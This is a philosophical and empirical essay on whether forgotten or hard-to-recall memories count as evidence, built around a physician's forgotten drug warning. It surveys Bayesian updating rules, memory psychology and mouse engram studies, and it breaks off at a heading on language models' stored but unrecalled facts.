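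This reply gives some support to the moderate view of evidence. Suppose the physician regards the question of interactions as settled and has no apparent reason to reconsider it. If reconsidering would bring back the stored warning, she could then rationally switch to drug B, even if it had been irrational to spend the time. But the reply works only if reconsidering is enough to bring the warning back, so it doesn't help if she would recall it only on hearing a particular colleague's name.

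It also doesn't help with Maria, whose case Barnett takes from John Greco. Last year Maria came to believe, for bad reasons, that the singer Dean Martin was Italian. She has since forgotten those reasons and has no other reason to doubt the belief. If she reopens the question, she won't find anything wrong with her reasoning, because she no longer remembers it. Someone who holds a synchronic view has to treat her like a second Maria who had good reasons and forgot them, and so has to say that the first is justified if the second is. On a diachronic view, the bad reasons can count against the first Maria's belief even though she has forgotten them.

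Barnett grants that Maria can't now justifiably give up her belief, so to defend the diachronic view he has to deny that she can justifiably keep it. He could say that people face dilemmas only through their own fault, which would apply to Maria but not to Tamron. But he worries that a theory that lets Maria neither keep her belief nor give it up offers inconsistent guidance, whoever is to blame.

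He prefers to describe her options as extended over time:

- believe it last year and keep believing it now;
- believe it last year and give it up now;
- withhold belief last year and change her mind now;
- withhold belief last year and keep withholding it now.

Maria should have taken the last option, which would have left her with no belief to keep or give up today. Since the best option involves doing neither, Barnett can say that Maria ought not to give up a belief now without implying that she ought to keep one.

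A natural objection is that Maria has already formed the belief, so her only options now are to keep it or give it up. Barnett answers with an example from Holly Goldman, in which Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. Jones shouldn't change lanes, but she is going to, and if she does, she will disrupt traffic less by accelerating. If she accelerates without changing lanes, she will hit the truck. One can accept that changing lanes and accelerating is better than changing lanes without accelerating, and still deny that she should accelerate, because she should stay in her lane at her present speed. Similarly, Barnett can accept that forming the belief and keeping it is better than forming it and giving it up for no reason, but deny that Maria should believe it now.

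The objector can point out that Jones still has time to stay in her lane, while Maria can't change what she believed last year. Barnett replies that all thinking takes time. To form a belief well, a person often has to consider some evidence, recall more and make several inferences, so a theory that judged only instantaneous responses would misdescribe how people think. He sees no principled reason why an option can last several minutes but not a year. He calls this reply tentative and isn't certain that his defence of the diachronic view is correct.

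The reply is more convincing as an assessment of Maria's conduct over the year than as advice for today. Barnett rejects dilemmas partly because he thinks norms should guide people's attitudes, but Maria can't now follow a norm that requires her to have withheld belief last year. If a friend offers her a bet on where Dean Martin came from, she needs to know how confident to be, and she can't work that out from Barnett's four options.

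They also give an awkward result when a person has forgotten the conclusion along with the evidence. The physician once had good reason to believe that the interaction is especially dangerous in patients over seventy. The best of her options over time seems to be believing this when she read the trial and still believing it now. So it seems she ought to believe it today, although nothing in her memory suggests it. Barnett could reply that she didn't choose to forget, so continuing to believe it was not an option she passed over. That is reasonable, but it leaves him with no argument that the forgotten trial still counts when she prescribes for an eighty-year-old.

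## Probability models of memory loss and limited access

The disputes over Sally and Maria are about whether a person may keep a belief, but the physician also needs to know how confident to be that the drugs interact. Bayesian epistemologists represent a person's confidence in a claim as a number, called her credence, which runs from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Their standard rule for how credences should change when someone learns something gives odd results when someone forgets.

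### Why a certainty never lapses

The rule is called conditionalization. When a person learns some proposition E and nothing else, her new credence in any hypothesis H should equal her old credence in H given E:

new credence in H = old credence in (H and E) ÷ old credence in E

Suppose the physician starts out 2% confident that the two medicines interact. She thinks she has an 84% chance of coming across a warning if they do, and a 4% chance if they don't, since some warnings are false alarms. Her credence that there is an interaction and she will come across a warning is 0.02 × 0.84 = 0.0168. Her credence that there is no interaction but she will come across a warning is 0.98 × 0.04 = 0.0392, so her total credence that she will come across one is 0.056. When she reads one, her credence in an interaction should rise to 0.0168 ÷ 0.056, which is 30%.

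She is now also certain that she read the warning, and under the rule she can never become less certain of it. Martin Smith (2013) gives a short proof in *Quitting Certainties*, a review of a book by Michael Titelbaum. If someone's credence in H is already 1, then for any E, her credence in "H and E" equals her credence in E. Her new credence in H is the ratio of the two, so it is also 1. Richard Jeffrey devised a looser rule for experiences that don't make a person certain of anything, such as a glimpse of cloth by candlelight. Her new credence in H is then a weighted average of her old credences in H given each thing she might have seen. If she was certain of H, every number in that average is 1, so she stays certain under this rule too.

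In 1991 William Talbott described an ordinary case in which conditionalization seems wrong. He is certain tonight that he is having spaghetti for dinner. A year from now he won't remember what he ate on this date. If he has spaghetti about one evening in ten, he should then be about 10% confident that he had it tonight. He will have learned many things by then, but none of them will be evidence against spaghetti, so conditionalization would keep him certain. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, makes the same point with an example about breakfast cereal, and adds that the rule assumes a person's evidence only grows.

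A defender could say that conditionalization is a rule about learning and doesn't cover forgetting, but Hedden answers that it is then not a full account of how beliefs should change. A defender could also say that it describes an ideal thinker, who never forgets, but this gives the rest of us no advice and makes a fault in Talbott's memory look like a fault in his reasoning. Once he has forgotten the meal, it would be bizarre for him to be certain that it was spaghetti.

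### Shangri-La

Frank Arntzenius published a stranger case in 2003, in which a traveller seems to lose a certainty although her memory works perfectly. Guardians toss a fair coin to decide whether she travels to Shangri-La by the mountains (heads) or by the sea (tails). They leave mountain travellers' memories alone, but when sea travellers arrive, the guardians replace their memories of the journey with false ones of the mountains. The traveller knows all this before she sets out, and the coin lands heads.

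| When | What she has to go on | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | The coin is fair | 0.5 |
| On the mountain road | She sees mountains, as she would only after heads | (0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1 |
| In Shangri-La | She seems to remember mountains, as she would after heads or tails | (0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5 |

Most people who discuss the case accept the last line. If the guardians' trick worked on only three in four sea travellers, her credence on arrival would be 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.375), or about 57%, and if it never worked she could stay certain. Her credence therefore falls to one half because she knows what happens to people who go by the sea.

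But she already knew this on the road, when she was certain of heads. She learns nothing about the coin as she walks through the gate, so conditionalization gives her no reason to change her mind. The last line of the table follows only if she starts again from one half and treats her apparent memory, instead of the mountains she saw, as her evidence.

Weatherson illustrates the puzzle by giving the traveller, whom he calls Hugh, a hidden camera in his glasses. His friend Laurie watches the journey on a distant screen. Hugh and Laurie saw the same road and nobody has tampered with either of them, yet it seems that Laurie can remain certain of the route and Hugh can't. A natural explanation is that their evidence is what they now seem to remember, rather than what they saw. Hugh would have the same memories now whichever way he came, but Laurie's would be different if he had taken another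 route.

### Hedden's time-slices

Many philosophers take Shangri-La to support the synchronic view, on which only the present matters. Hedden develops this view into time-slice rationality, the theory that what a person ought to believe at a given time doesn't depend directly on what she believes at other times. On this theory, her opinions about her own past or future beliefs should also affect her in the same way as her opinions about other people's beliefs.

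Besides Shangri-La, Hedden uses a puzzle about personal identity. A woman steps into a machine in New York that scans and destroys her body, and two exact copies appear, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she is either of them. Conditionalization tells a copy to update from the woman's credences only if the copy is her. But to know what the copy in Los Angeles should think about quantum mechanics, it seems enough to ask what evidence it has now. Hedden would therefore replace conditionalization with a rule about which credences a person's present total evidence supports, however she got it.

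Hedden's view doesn't commit the physician to 2%. Hedden requires only that what a person should believe depends on her present mental states, and explicitly rejects the stronger demand that she have special access to them. A warning still in the physician's memory is plausibly one of those states, so the view is compatible with 30%. It excludes the warning only once no trace of it remains in her memory.

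By contrast, Schwarz argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that a person whose evidence gets worse should keep the beliefs that her better evidence supported. In discussing Shangri-La, Schwarz imagines that the mountain traveller can choose, just before the gate, how her credence will change when she goes through. If she wants it to be accurate, she should choose to stay certain that she came by the mountains. A common measure of inaccuracy is the square of the difference between a credence and the truth value, which is 1 for a true claim. On this measure, she expects an inaccuracy of 0 if she stays certain and 0.25 if her credence drops to one half.

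Schwarz adds that a person who gives up such beliefs is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. For example, on the mountain road she would pay $9 for a ticket worth $10 if the coin landed heads. In Shangri-La, where her credence in heads is one half, she would sell it for $6. She then loses $3 however the coin landed.

Hedden replies to arguments of this kind that two people with different information can each act sensibly and still end up worse off together, and that the same can happen to one person at two times. Talbott would also lose money on the ticket, because he would buy a bet on spaghetti tonight and sell it for less in a year. Few people would call him irrational for that. Schwarz's argument about accuracy is better, because the mountain traveller, unlike Talbott, still has the belief and could keep it. But a sea traveller with false memories would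 also seem to remember being certain on the mountain road, and would think that she too was keeping a well-founded belief.

### Weatherson's variant

Weatherson accepts that Hugh should lose his certainty but denies that only the present matters. In his variant, an attendant offers each traveller toast with Vegemite or Marmite. Sati has always preferred Vegemite, so she takes it and goes by the mountains. When she arrives, she learns that the guardians dislike people who choose Marmite and toss a coin for each of them. Those who lose the toss go by the sea, and on arrival they get false memories of the mountains, of choosing Vegemite and of having preferred it all their lives. Nobody who chose Vegemite is at risk. Joe chose Marmite, lost the toss and now seems to remember just what Sati remembers.

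According to Weatherson, Sati knows that she came by the mountains, while Joe shouldn't be very confident that he did. If evidence determines what it is reasonable to believe, they must have different evidence, even though their present states are the same. Weatherson concludes that a fact a person once knew can stay in her evidence, but drops out if she forgets it or gets a good reason to distrust her memory. Hugh has such a reason, since a different coin toss would have given him false memories. Sati has learned only that she would have had a reason to distrust her memory if she had been a different sort of person.

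Someone who thinks that only the present matters could answer with a calculation. Suppose 90 travellers in 100 choose Vegemite. Of the ten who choose Marmite, five go by the sea and get false memories. Then 95 travellers seem to remember choosing Vegemite and seeing mountains, and 90 of them are right, so perhaps Sati and Joe should both be about 95% confident. Weatherson thinks this calculation has the wrong starting point, because Sati knows that she chose Vegemite, and given that fact the chance that anyone tampered with her memory is zero. Which probabilities are reasonable for her depends on what evidence she has, so we can't use those probabilities to find out what her evidence is.

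He is right about the order of explanation, but his argument also depends on the verdict on Joe, which is less certain. Joe cannot notice that anything is wrong, so one could well say that he is reasonable but unlucky.

Weatherson's theory gives 30% for a physician who remembers the warning. He is less confident about facts that a person recalls only when prompted. In his example, Ankati is pleased that she hasn't had to change planes at O'Hare for over five years. Then a friend mentions Ankati's trip to Hong Kong, and she remembers that she came back through O'Hare. If she had believed this all along, her beliefs were inconsistent when the conversation began. If she hadn't, it is hard to say that the stopover itself is her evidence for what she now believes, and Weatherson finds the rival theory more plausible here than usual. A physician who needs a colleague's name to recall the warning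 is in much the same position as Ankati.

### Titelbaum's rule

Titelbaum (2007), in *Unlearning What You Have Learned*, keeps a rule that connects credences at different times but changes it to allow for forgetting. His rule, Generalized Conditionalization, compares any two times:

later credence in H, given every certainty lost in between = earlier credence in H, given every certainty gained in between

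If the person has lost nothing, this is the ordinary rule. Wilson (2014), in *Quitting Certainties*, another review of Titelbaum's book, explains the idea behind the rule. What a fact is evidence for shouldn't depend on whether a person is certain of it or merely supposing it, so she should have the same credences when she is certain of one thing and supposes another as when she supposes the first and is certain of the second.

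In Smith's example, his credence that a die will land on six is 1/6 before he rolls it. He sees it land on six and becomes certain that it did. A year later he has forgotten the result. His relevant certainties are then the same as they were before the roll, so the rule returns his credence to 1/6.

The physician's case works similarly if she has lost her memory of the warning. Nothing relevant separates her situation now from her situation before she read it, so her credence in an interaction should be 2% again. Since just after reading it, she has lost one certainty, that she read a warning, so her credence in an interaction *given that she read one* should still be 30%. These results are consistent. She is now 5.6% confident that she once read a warning, which contributes 0.056 × 0.30 = 0.0168 to her 2% credence in an interaction. The remaining 0.0032 comes from the possibility that the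 drugs interact and she never saw a warning. If a reliable colleague told her that she had read one, her credence should return to 30%.

The rule doesn't determine whether the physician has lost the warning when it is still in memory but she can't recall it. Applying the rule requires a list of what she is certain of, or committed to being certain of, at each time. The answer is 30% if the stored warning is on the list and 2% if it isn't. The answer in Shangri-La also depends on such a list, since the rule gives one half only if the mountain traveller is no longer entitled to be certain of what she saw. Dunn (2010), in *Bayesian Epistemology and Having Evidence*, argues that Bayesians need a separate account of what it is to have evidence, and proposes one based on reliability.

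Titelbaum's rule also has nearly the same results as Hedden's theory, although only Titelbaum's refers to the past. Wilson points out that if a body of evidence permits just one set of credences, the rule is essentially equivalent to starting from a person's credences before she had any evidence and conditionalizing on whatever she is certain of now, which is less if she has forgotten things.

Smith's main objection is that people usually forget gradually. At some point he stops being quite certain that the die landed on six. If he has gained no other relevant certainties, the rule makes his credence fall at once from 1 to 1/6, when it should fall only to about 0.99. Titelbaum could say that Smith is still certain that he *seems to remember* a six, which supports 0.99. But that certainty will fade too, and then the problem returns. Titelbaum doesn't claim that his framework covers every case.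 This gap could matter to a physician who has only a vague feeling that something was wrong with drug A. Her credence should probably be between 2% and 30%, and anything above about 3.6% makes drug B the better choice.

### Access tables

All these theories give a person one set of credences at a time. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, argue that one set is not enough to describe someone who can use a piece of information for some purposes but not others. They compare memory to a telephone book. Before people could search for numbers online, hackers prized "reverse" telephone books, which listed entries in order of number. The ordinary book contained the same information, but finding the name for a number meant reading through hundreds of pages.

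In Elga and Rayo's main example, Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H. But when asked for the name of the person in 23-H, he groans, says that he knows it, and can't answer. Elga and Rayo describe him with an access table, which pairs each situation with the information immediately available to him in it.

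| Situation | Information available to Jack |
|---|---|
| He hears a name and has to give the apartment | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| He hears an apartment number and has to give the name | Nothing relevant |

A single list of Jack's beliefs can't do this. He should be able to answer both questions if the list includes the belief that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, and neither if it doesn't. Palermos would say that Jack has no such belief until a question makes him form it. Elga and Rayo reply that something in his mind must explain why he answers one question so easily. If it is a memory, then a full description of his mind has to include which questions bring that memory back, as the table was meant to do.

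The situations in an access table can also be tasks or puzzles. Many people can't say straight away whether they loop the lace around their right thumb when they tie their shoes, but they can find out by tying them. One puzzle is whether any English word ends in "mt". Most readers already know how to spell "dreamt", and Elga and Rayo think solving the puzzle makes this information available for a new purpose. McCain's moderate view is also relative to a question, but it allows time for reflection, whereas an access table includes only what a person can use at once.

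Several philosophers, including Aaron Norby, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, object that such a description of a divided mind may merely list what a person does in each situation. If so, saying that Jack can't produce the name because that row of his table is empty explains nothing. Elga and Rayo accept that the objection would hold if every situation had its own row. They want rows narrow enough to capture most of what a person is disposed to do and broad enough to show a pattern. Jack's first row, for instance, predicts both that he can answer a question about Beatrice Ogden and that he can deliver a letter addressed to her.

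The reply shows that tables can be useful for prediction. It doesn't explain what about Jack's memory makes one direction easy and the other hard, which Elga and Rayo deliberately leave to psychologists. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's own theory of separate fragments is an explanation of that kind.

For decisions, Elga and Rayo prefer to put credences in the rows. The rational choice is then the one with the highest expected value according to the row for the person's present situation. If a question about interactions would bring the warning back to the physician at once, her table looks like this:

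| Situation | Credence in an interaction | Value of drug A | Value of drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a drug | 2% | 7.8 | 6 |
| Answering a question about interactions | 30% | −23 | 6 |

She therefore has both numbers at the same time. Drug A is the rational choice while she is choosing, but if a nurse then asks about interactions, the rational choice becomes drug B. This treats information she can't immediately use as irrelevant to what she should do now, which someone who holds the wide view would reject. The result also depends on how broad the rows are. If choosing a drug and answering a question about its interactions belonged in the same row, that row would need a single number, and the theory doesn't determine which.

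Even in the first row, the physician has a reason to ask herself the question. Suppose she is 5.6% confident that she once read a warning, as before, and is sure that asking would bring it to mind. If she had read one, she would switch from a drug worth −23 to one worth 6, a gain of 29. Asking is therefore worth 0.056 × 29, or about 1.6, nearly as much as the difference between the two drugs by her current estimates. If asking had only a one-in-ten chance of bringing to mind a warning she had read, it would be worth about 0.16.

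## Experiments and patient reports on what human memory keeps but cannot recall

How much the physician gains by asking herself about interactions depends on how likely the question is to remind her of a stored warning. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tried to measure how much people keep in memory but cannot recall, usually by finding a cue or task that helps them recall it later.

### Recalling words with and without cues

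*Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966) introduced the distinction between available and accessible items with an experiment on 929 high-school pupils in the Toronto area. The pupils heard a list of 12, 24 or 48 words once. A category name came before each word or small group of words, as in "weapons: bomb, cannon", and the pupils knew they had to remember only the words. Immediately afterwards, half the pupils wrote down what they could recall on a sheet of blank lines, and the other half did so on a sheet that listed the category names.

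The category names helped most when the list had 48 words, each from a different category. Pupils who saw the names recalled about 35 words on average, and those with blank sheets recalled about 16. Both groups had heard the list under the same conditions, so they must have had the same information in memory when the test began. When the pupils with blank sheets then saw the names, they recalled more words on almost every list, though never as many as those who had seen the names from the start.

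A pupil who sees "weapons" might guess "cannon", so Tulving and Pearlstone estimated the effect of guessing from data on which words people think of when they hear a category. On one 24-word list, pupils who were given the category names wrote down 3.1 more words than the others. Guessing would have made about 0.16 of those extra words correct, but they got 1.7 more right. They also made more mistakes. On average, 2.6 of the 17.7 words they wrote fitted a category but weren't on the list. Similarly, a question about interactions might lead the physician to recall a warning about some other drug.

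The category names helped pupils recall words from more categories, but not more words from each category they remembered. If medical knowledge works the same way, a physician who isn't thinking about drug interactions may fail to recall everything she knows about them, not just one warning.

Recall also varies when the cue stays the same. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment in which people studied a list of words and tried to recall it three times in a row. They recalled only about half of the words every time. This fits Perrine's idea that a person can fail to recall a fact and still be able to recall it, and it gives a physician who can't remember something some reason to try again.

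These experiments show that failing to recall something is poor evidence that memory has lost it. They don't show whether the words a pupil with a blank sheet failed to recall were part of her evidence about the list. Perrine's last rule counts as evidence what the pupil could bring to mind if something drew her attention to the question. A category name only draws attention to the question "Which weapons were on the list?", but it gives a hint about the question "Which words were on the list?" The rule's answer depends on which question we ask, and we can't choose between them by counting the words she recalls.

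### Words on the tip of the tongue

Sometimes people can't recall a word but feel it is about to come. For *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (1966), Brown and McNeill produced this state by reading definitions of 49 uncommon words to 56 students. Students who felt a word was on the tip of their tongue guessed its first letter and number of syllables, and listed any similar words that came to mind. Students searching for "sampan", a flat-bottomed boat, thought of "Saipan" and "sarong".

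The students reported 360 such states. In 233 of them, they either accepted the word the experimenter read out or came up with a different word that they had been looking for. They had guessed the first letter of these words correctly 57% of the time, whereas only 8% of the words they listed as similar in meaning had the right first letter. In the other 127 cases, they rejected the experimenter's word and never found their own, so nobody could check whether they had been close to recalling anything.

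Brown and McNeill asked students for guesses about a word they couldn't recall only if they felt close to recalling it. Koriat and Lieblich (1974), in *What does a person in a "TOT" state know*, also asked people who didn't feel close, and found that they could sometimes give correct details even when they reported not knowing the word. People still gave more correct details when a word was on the tip of their tongue. But Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, report that this may be because they guess more. Suppose someone in this state guesses the first letters of eight words out of ten and gets four right, but otherwise guesses only four out of ten and gets two right. She gets twice as many letters right in the tip-of-the-tongue state, but half of her guesses are right in both cases. Katherine McNeely-White, Cleary and Huebert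 found a similar pattern in a 2023 study when they counted only the guesses people made.

The feeling of knowing a word predicts whether people will later pick the right one from a set of alternatives. Someone who has this feeling therefore has some evidence that she knows the word, and she may also recall its first letter. Even the narrow view counts the feeling and the letter as evidence, because they are in her mind now. Similarly, if the physician remembers only that the problem with drug A had something to do with the liver, she can use that much on any view. Whether the rest of the warning is also part of her evidence is still disputed.

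### Feelings of knowing

People can also judge whether they know something when they don't feel close to recalling it. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested these judgments in two experiments, with 22 and 16 people. Participants tried to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. When they couldn't recall an answer, they predicted whether they would recognise it, and then took a multiple-choice test. Their predictions were fairly accurate.

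Schacter (1983), in *Feeling of Knowing in Episodic Memory*, used a similar method with 16 students, who studied 72 word pairs. He tested half of the pairs about twenty minutes later and the rest after a week. The students saw one word of each pair and tried to recall the other. They then predicted whether they would recognise it, and tried to pick it out from six words with similar meanings.

| | Recalled | Recognised, when they hadn't recalled it but predicted they would recognise it | Recognised, when they hadn't recalled it and predicted they wouldn't recognise it |
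|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 53% | 66% | 52% |
| After a week | 9% | 44% | 32% |

Guessing alone would give about 17%, so the students remembered something about many words they had expected not to recognise. This weakens one defence of the wide view, on which Sara's impression of having no idea about the weather defeats the support from her buried memory. Such an impression is some evidence that memory holds nothing useful, but it is often wrong.

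Schacter's figures also give a rough estimate of how much a feeling of knowing should affect the physician. Students had predicted success about 1.3 times as often for words they later recognised as for words they didn't. If a feeling that she knows something bad about drug A is equally informative, her credence that she once read a warning should rise from 5.6% to about 7%. Her credence in an interaction then rises from 2% to about 2.5%, and drug A is still the better choice. For drug B to be better, the feeling would have to be a little over twice as likely if she had read a warning as if she hadn't. The feeling might be that informative, because Schacter's students had seen all the words, and telling a learned fact from an entirely new one may be easier than predicting which learned words one will recognise.

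People may make these judgments without inspecting the missing item. Koriat (1995) argues that they rely on whatever partial information comes to mind, correct or not. They can also use general knowledge. Schacter points out that someone with no interest in baseball can correctly predict, without searching his memory, that he won't recognise the name of the Yankees' 1962 second baseman.

In Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, people with a stronger feeling of knowing tended to search their memory longer before giving up. The feeling can therefore help the physician decide whether to keep trying or open a handbook, even if it gives her no information about the content of the warning.

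### Relearning forgotten material

A person who can neither recall nor recognise something may still learn it faster the second time. In *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, Groninger and Groninger (1980) had 35 students learn 20 pairs of numbers and nouns, such as "17–queen". Two to four weeks later, the students tried to recall each noun from its number and then to match all the numbers with all the nouns. For each student, the experimenters took the pairs missed on both tests, left about half unchanged, and re-paired the numbers and nouns in the rest. After one more round of study, students recalled 38.3% of the unchanged pairs and 25.3% of the new ones.

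Since the new pairs used equally familiar numbers and nouns, memory must have kept something about the old pairings. Groninger and Groninger suggest it may have been a weak trace of the pair itself, or a connection the student had once used to remember it. For example, a student who had linked 49 with "money" through the gold rush of 1849 might think of the gold rush again when shown the two together, but not when shown 49 alone.

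Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues (2021), in *Two case studies of very long-term retention*, report a much longer interval. In 1954 the psychologist Richard Atkinson memorised lists of adjectives for his doctoral research. Sixty-seven years later he learned two lists made from the same words, half in their original order and half scrambled. Over repeated attempts, he correctly anticipated an average of 2.9 words in the original order and 1.6 in the scrambled order. He didn't notice that any of the words came from his dissertation. Atkinson co-wrote the paper, and he and his colleagues call the result only suggestive, because one person's results on two lists could easily be due to chance.

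Faster relearning shows that memory can keep traces too weak for ordinary tests to detect. But this effect appears only after the person receives the information again. If the physician had such a trace, she might learn the warning more quickly from a handbook, but the handbook would be her evidence. Before she opened it, the trace would be even less useful to her than Sara's memory of the rain, which Sara could at least recall after enough therapy. The trace also may not count as stored information that the drugs interact, which the wide view requires.

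### Memory without recollection in patients and adoptees

Some people with amnesia are affected by events they can't remember. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described a patient whose hand he had pricked with a hidden pin. She soon forgot the incident, but when he next reached for her hand she pulled it away. When he pressed her for a reason, she said that people sometimes hide pins in their hands, but she didn't recognise this idea as a memory.

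In 1984 Peter Graf, Larry Squire and George Mandler found a similar pattern with words. Amnesic patients studied a list and later saw the first three letters of words on it. When asked to write the first word that came to mind, they produced words from the list about as often as healthy people did, but they did worse than healthy people when asked to use the letters to recall the list. Maxcey and colleagues also cite evidence that people with Alzheimer's disease can long retain what they have learned without awareness.

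These patients resemble Martin and Deutscher's painter, because the content comes to mind without any sign that it comes from the past. A patient who writes "cannon" may have no reason to think it was on the list. If she learned that the words she thinks of first often come from the list, she could use that as evidence that "cannon" did too. Claparède's patient is also a little like Connie, who slips away from a dangerous man without consciously thinking about why he is dangerous. Someone who thinks Connie's unconscious beliefs are part of her evidence could say the same about the patient's stored information about the pinprick. But Connie could presumably explain her behaviour if someone asked, while the patient couldn't say that Claparède had hurt her.

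Early experience can also have lasting effects in people without amnesia. *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees* describes people born in China and adopted by Swedish families at an average age of 18 months. After more than 15 years with essentially no exposure to Chinese, their brains still responded to differences between Chinese tones much as native speakers' brains did. It is less clear whether such traces help people relearn the language. *Early development of abstract language knowledge* reports that people exposed to Hindi only in infancy were later better than their classmates at telling its consonants apart, but that adoptees from Korea showed no such advantage after about two years of studying Korean. A brain response to a tone is more like Stich's rules of grammar than like a forgotten fact, because it affects how a person hears certain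 sounds but she can't use it as a premise in an argument.

### Bringing back fear in mice

Neuroscientists can test more directly in mice whether a memory that no cue brings back is gone. *United states of amnesia* traces the idea behind their experiments to Richard Semon, who proposed in 1904 that an experience leaves a lasting change in particular brain cells, which he called an engram, and that reactivating these cells produces recall. *Optogenetics in neurobiology and neurodegenerative disorders* explains how researchers can now make the cells that are active during learning produce a light-sensitive protein, and later activate those cells by shining light into the brain.

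In 2015 Tomás Ryan and colleagues used this method on mice that had received a shock in a particular chamber. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* reports that just after training they injected the mice with a drug that stops cells from making the proteins needed to strengthen their connections. The mice later behaved as though they had forgotten the shock. But when light activated the labelled cells, the fear returned. Something about the training had survived, although the chamber no longer triggered it.

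Other experiments have found similar effects with different kinds of forgetting. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, mice received shocks at 17 days old, an age from which they normally lose their memories. At 63 days, they froze when light activated the cells labelled during that training. Mice with just as many labelled cells but no shocks in infancy didn't freeze, so the light alone didn't cause the fear. *Optogenetics* reports that stimulation also restored lost memories in mice with a condition like early Alzheimer's disease.

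A memory restored by stimulation can even remain accessible after the stimulation ends. *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* describes mice that had met another mouse but, after losing sleep, no longer treated it as familiar. Two days after light had activated the relevant cells, the mice recognised it without further stimulation. The researchers suggest that the stimulation may have acted like a new episode of learning. If so, the treatment partly produced the later recognition, although it could work only because the cells had kept something from the first meeting.

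More recent work makes it harder to treat the light as an especially good reminder. In *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025) found that both labelled and unlabelled cells changed their firing rates, while the network kept its usual structure instead of copying the pattern the light imposed. In *Deconstruction of a Memory Engram Reveals Distinct Ensembles Recruited at Learning*, researchers labelled four groups of cells active at different moments of training. Stimulating two of the groups made mice act as though they remembered, but neither group was especially active when mice remembered naturally. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* adds that stimulation also affects cells outside the engram, so a mouse's improvement may not be due to the engram alone.

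Freezing also reveals little about what a mouse remembers, because a mouse can freeze without representing which chamber it was in or what happened there. According to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, researchers have used the same technique to give mice false memories. The experiments on apparently lost memories are still good evidence that some of them leave a usable trace.

If the physician's warning were in a similar condition, no question from a nurse would bring it back. McCain's and Perrine's rules would exclude it, as they exclude Sara's memory. The wide view would include it if the trace were specific enough to count as information about the drugs. Knowing that a laser could restore the warning would show only that some trace of it remained, so it wouldn't belong in the last column of the table of rules. That wouldn't help us choose between these views.

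### How remembering rebuilds content

Even when a cue works, what a person recalls is partly a reconstruction. *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs* summarises evidence that information changes at several stages of memory. When a person takes something in, she loses most of the detail and combines the gist with what she already knows. The content changes again as it settles into long-term memory.

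Recalling a memory changes it further. A leading question can add details to a witness's recollection, and people who study a list of words on one theme, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", are more likely to recall the theme word "sleep" although it wasn't on the list. But witnesses who are asked to picture the setting, or to go through the events in different orders, can recall a good deal that they thought they had lost.

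Successful recall at a later attempt therefore shows that memory had kept something relevant, but not that it had kept everything the person now reports. If the physician reports after a leading question that drug A causes bleeding, the detail about bleeding may have come from the question.

Frise uses this research to argue that if a belief requires a stored representation, people have no stored beliefs. One reason is that memory mostly keeps fragments, and people generate the content from them when they need it. We can't say that someone already represents whatever she could generate this way, because she could also generate many thoughts that would be new to her.

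His other reason is that memory doesn't store information *as believed*. Someone who imagined beer in the fridge may store much the same representation as someone who saw it there. When a person recalls that representation, her mind uses clues such as the amount of detail to judge whether it came from experience or imagination, and so whether to accept it. If the clues are misleading, she could act on something she only imagined. If a stored representation were a belief just because it would guide action in some circumstances, she would already believe everything she has imagined and still has in memory.

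Frise's argument gives anyone who wants to keep stored beliefs a reason to prefer dispositionalism, since it doesn't require stored representations, though he doesn't conclude that it is true. He also offers representationalists a substitute, a derivative sense in which a person has a stored belief if she is disposed to believe the proposition and to think that she believed it before, and isn't disposed to think that she has since changed her mind. A physician who would recall the interaction as soon as a nurse asked meets these conditions. Claparède's patient doesn't, because the idea of a hidden pin didn't seem to her like something she had believed before.

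Frise concedes that memory stores information and that some well-memorised facts may persist unchanged, and a representationalist can build a good reply on these two points. Losing detail needn't change the content of a belief. A physician can forget the wording of a warning, and where she read it, while still representing that two drugs interact. Memory may preserve such a belief by extracting the gist. People also give the same answer about Lincoln's home state for decades, across many different questions, and the simplest explanation is that something fairly stable in memory represents it. How many stored beliefs people have is an empirical question, even if Frise thinks it would be odd for them to have stored beliefs only in well-memorised facts.

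His point about imagination is harder to answer. A representationalist could say that a stored item is a belief if the person would normally accept it as true on recalling it, but not if she would do so only when misled. Frise would no doubt point out that this makes belief depend partly on dispositions, but the account still requires a stored representation. It also explains why the imagined beer doesn't count as a belief. I think this reply succeeds for simple facts that people recall reliably, but it is much less convincing for a half-remembered warning whose content varies with the question asked.

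That variation is a problem for the wide view even if people can have evidence they don't believe. Suppose one cue would lead the physician to recall that drug A is dangerous with her patient's medicine, and another would lead her to recall only that it is dangerous in large doses. Someone who counts everything in memory as evidence has to say which of these facts she has stored before she gets either cue. If her memory holds only fragments that could produce either recollection, her stored information may not support any definite probability that the drugs interact.

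## Experiments on facts that language models store but fail to recall

Unlike psychologists testing people, researchers can ask a language model the same question many times without earlier attempts affecting later ones, and they can train a small model on invented facts so that they know exactly what it had a chance to learn. Several groups have used these methods to find out how often a model's weights hold a fact that the model doesn't produce.

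### The WikiProfile test

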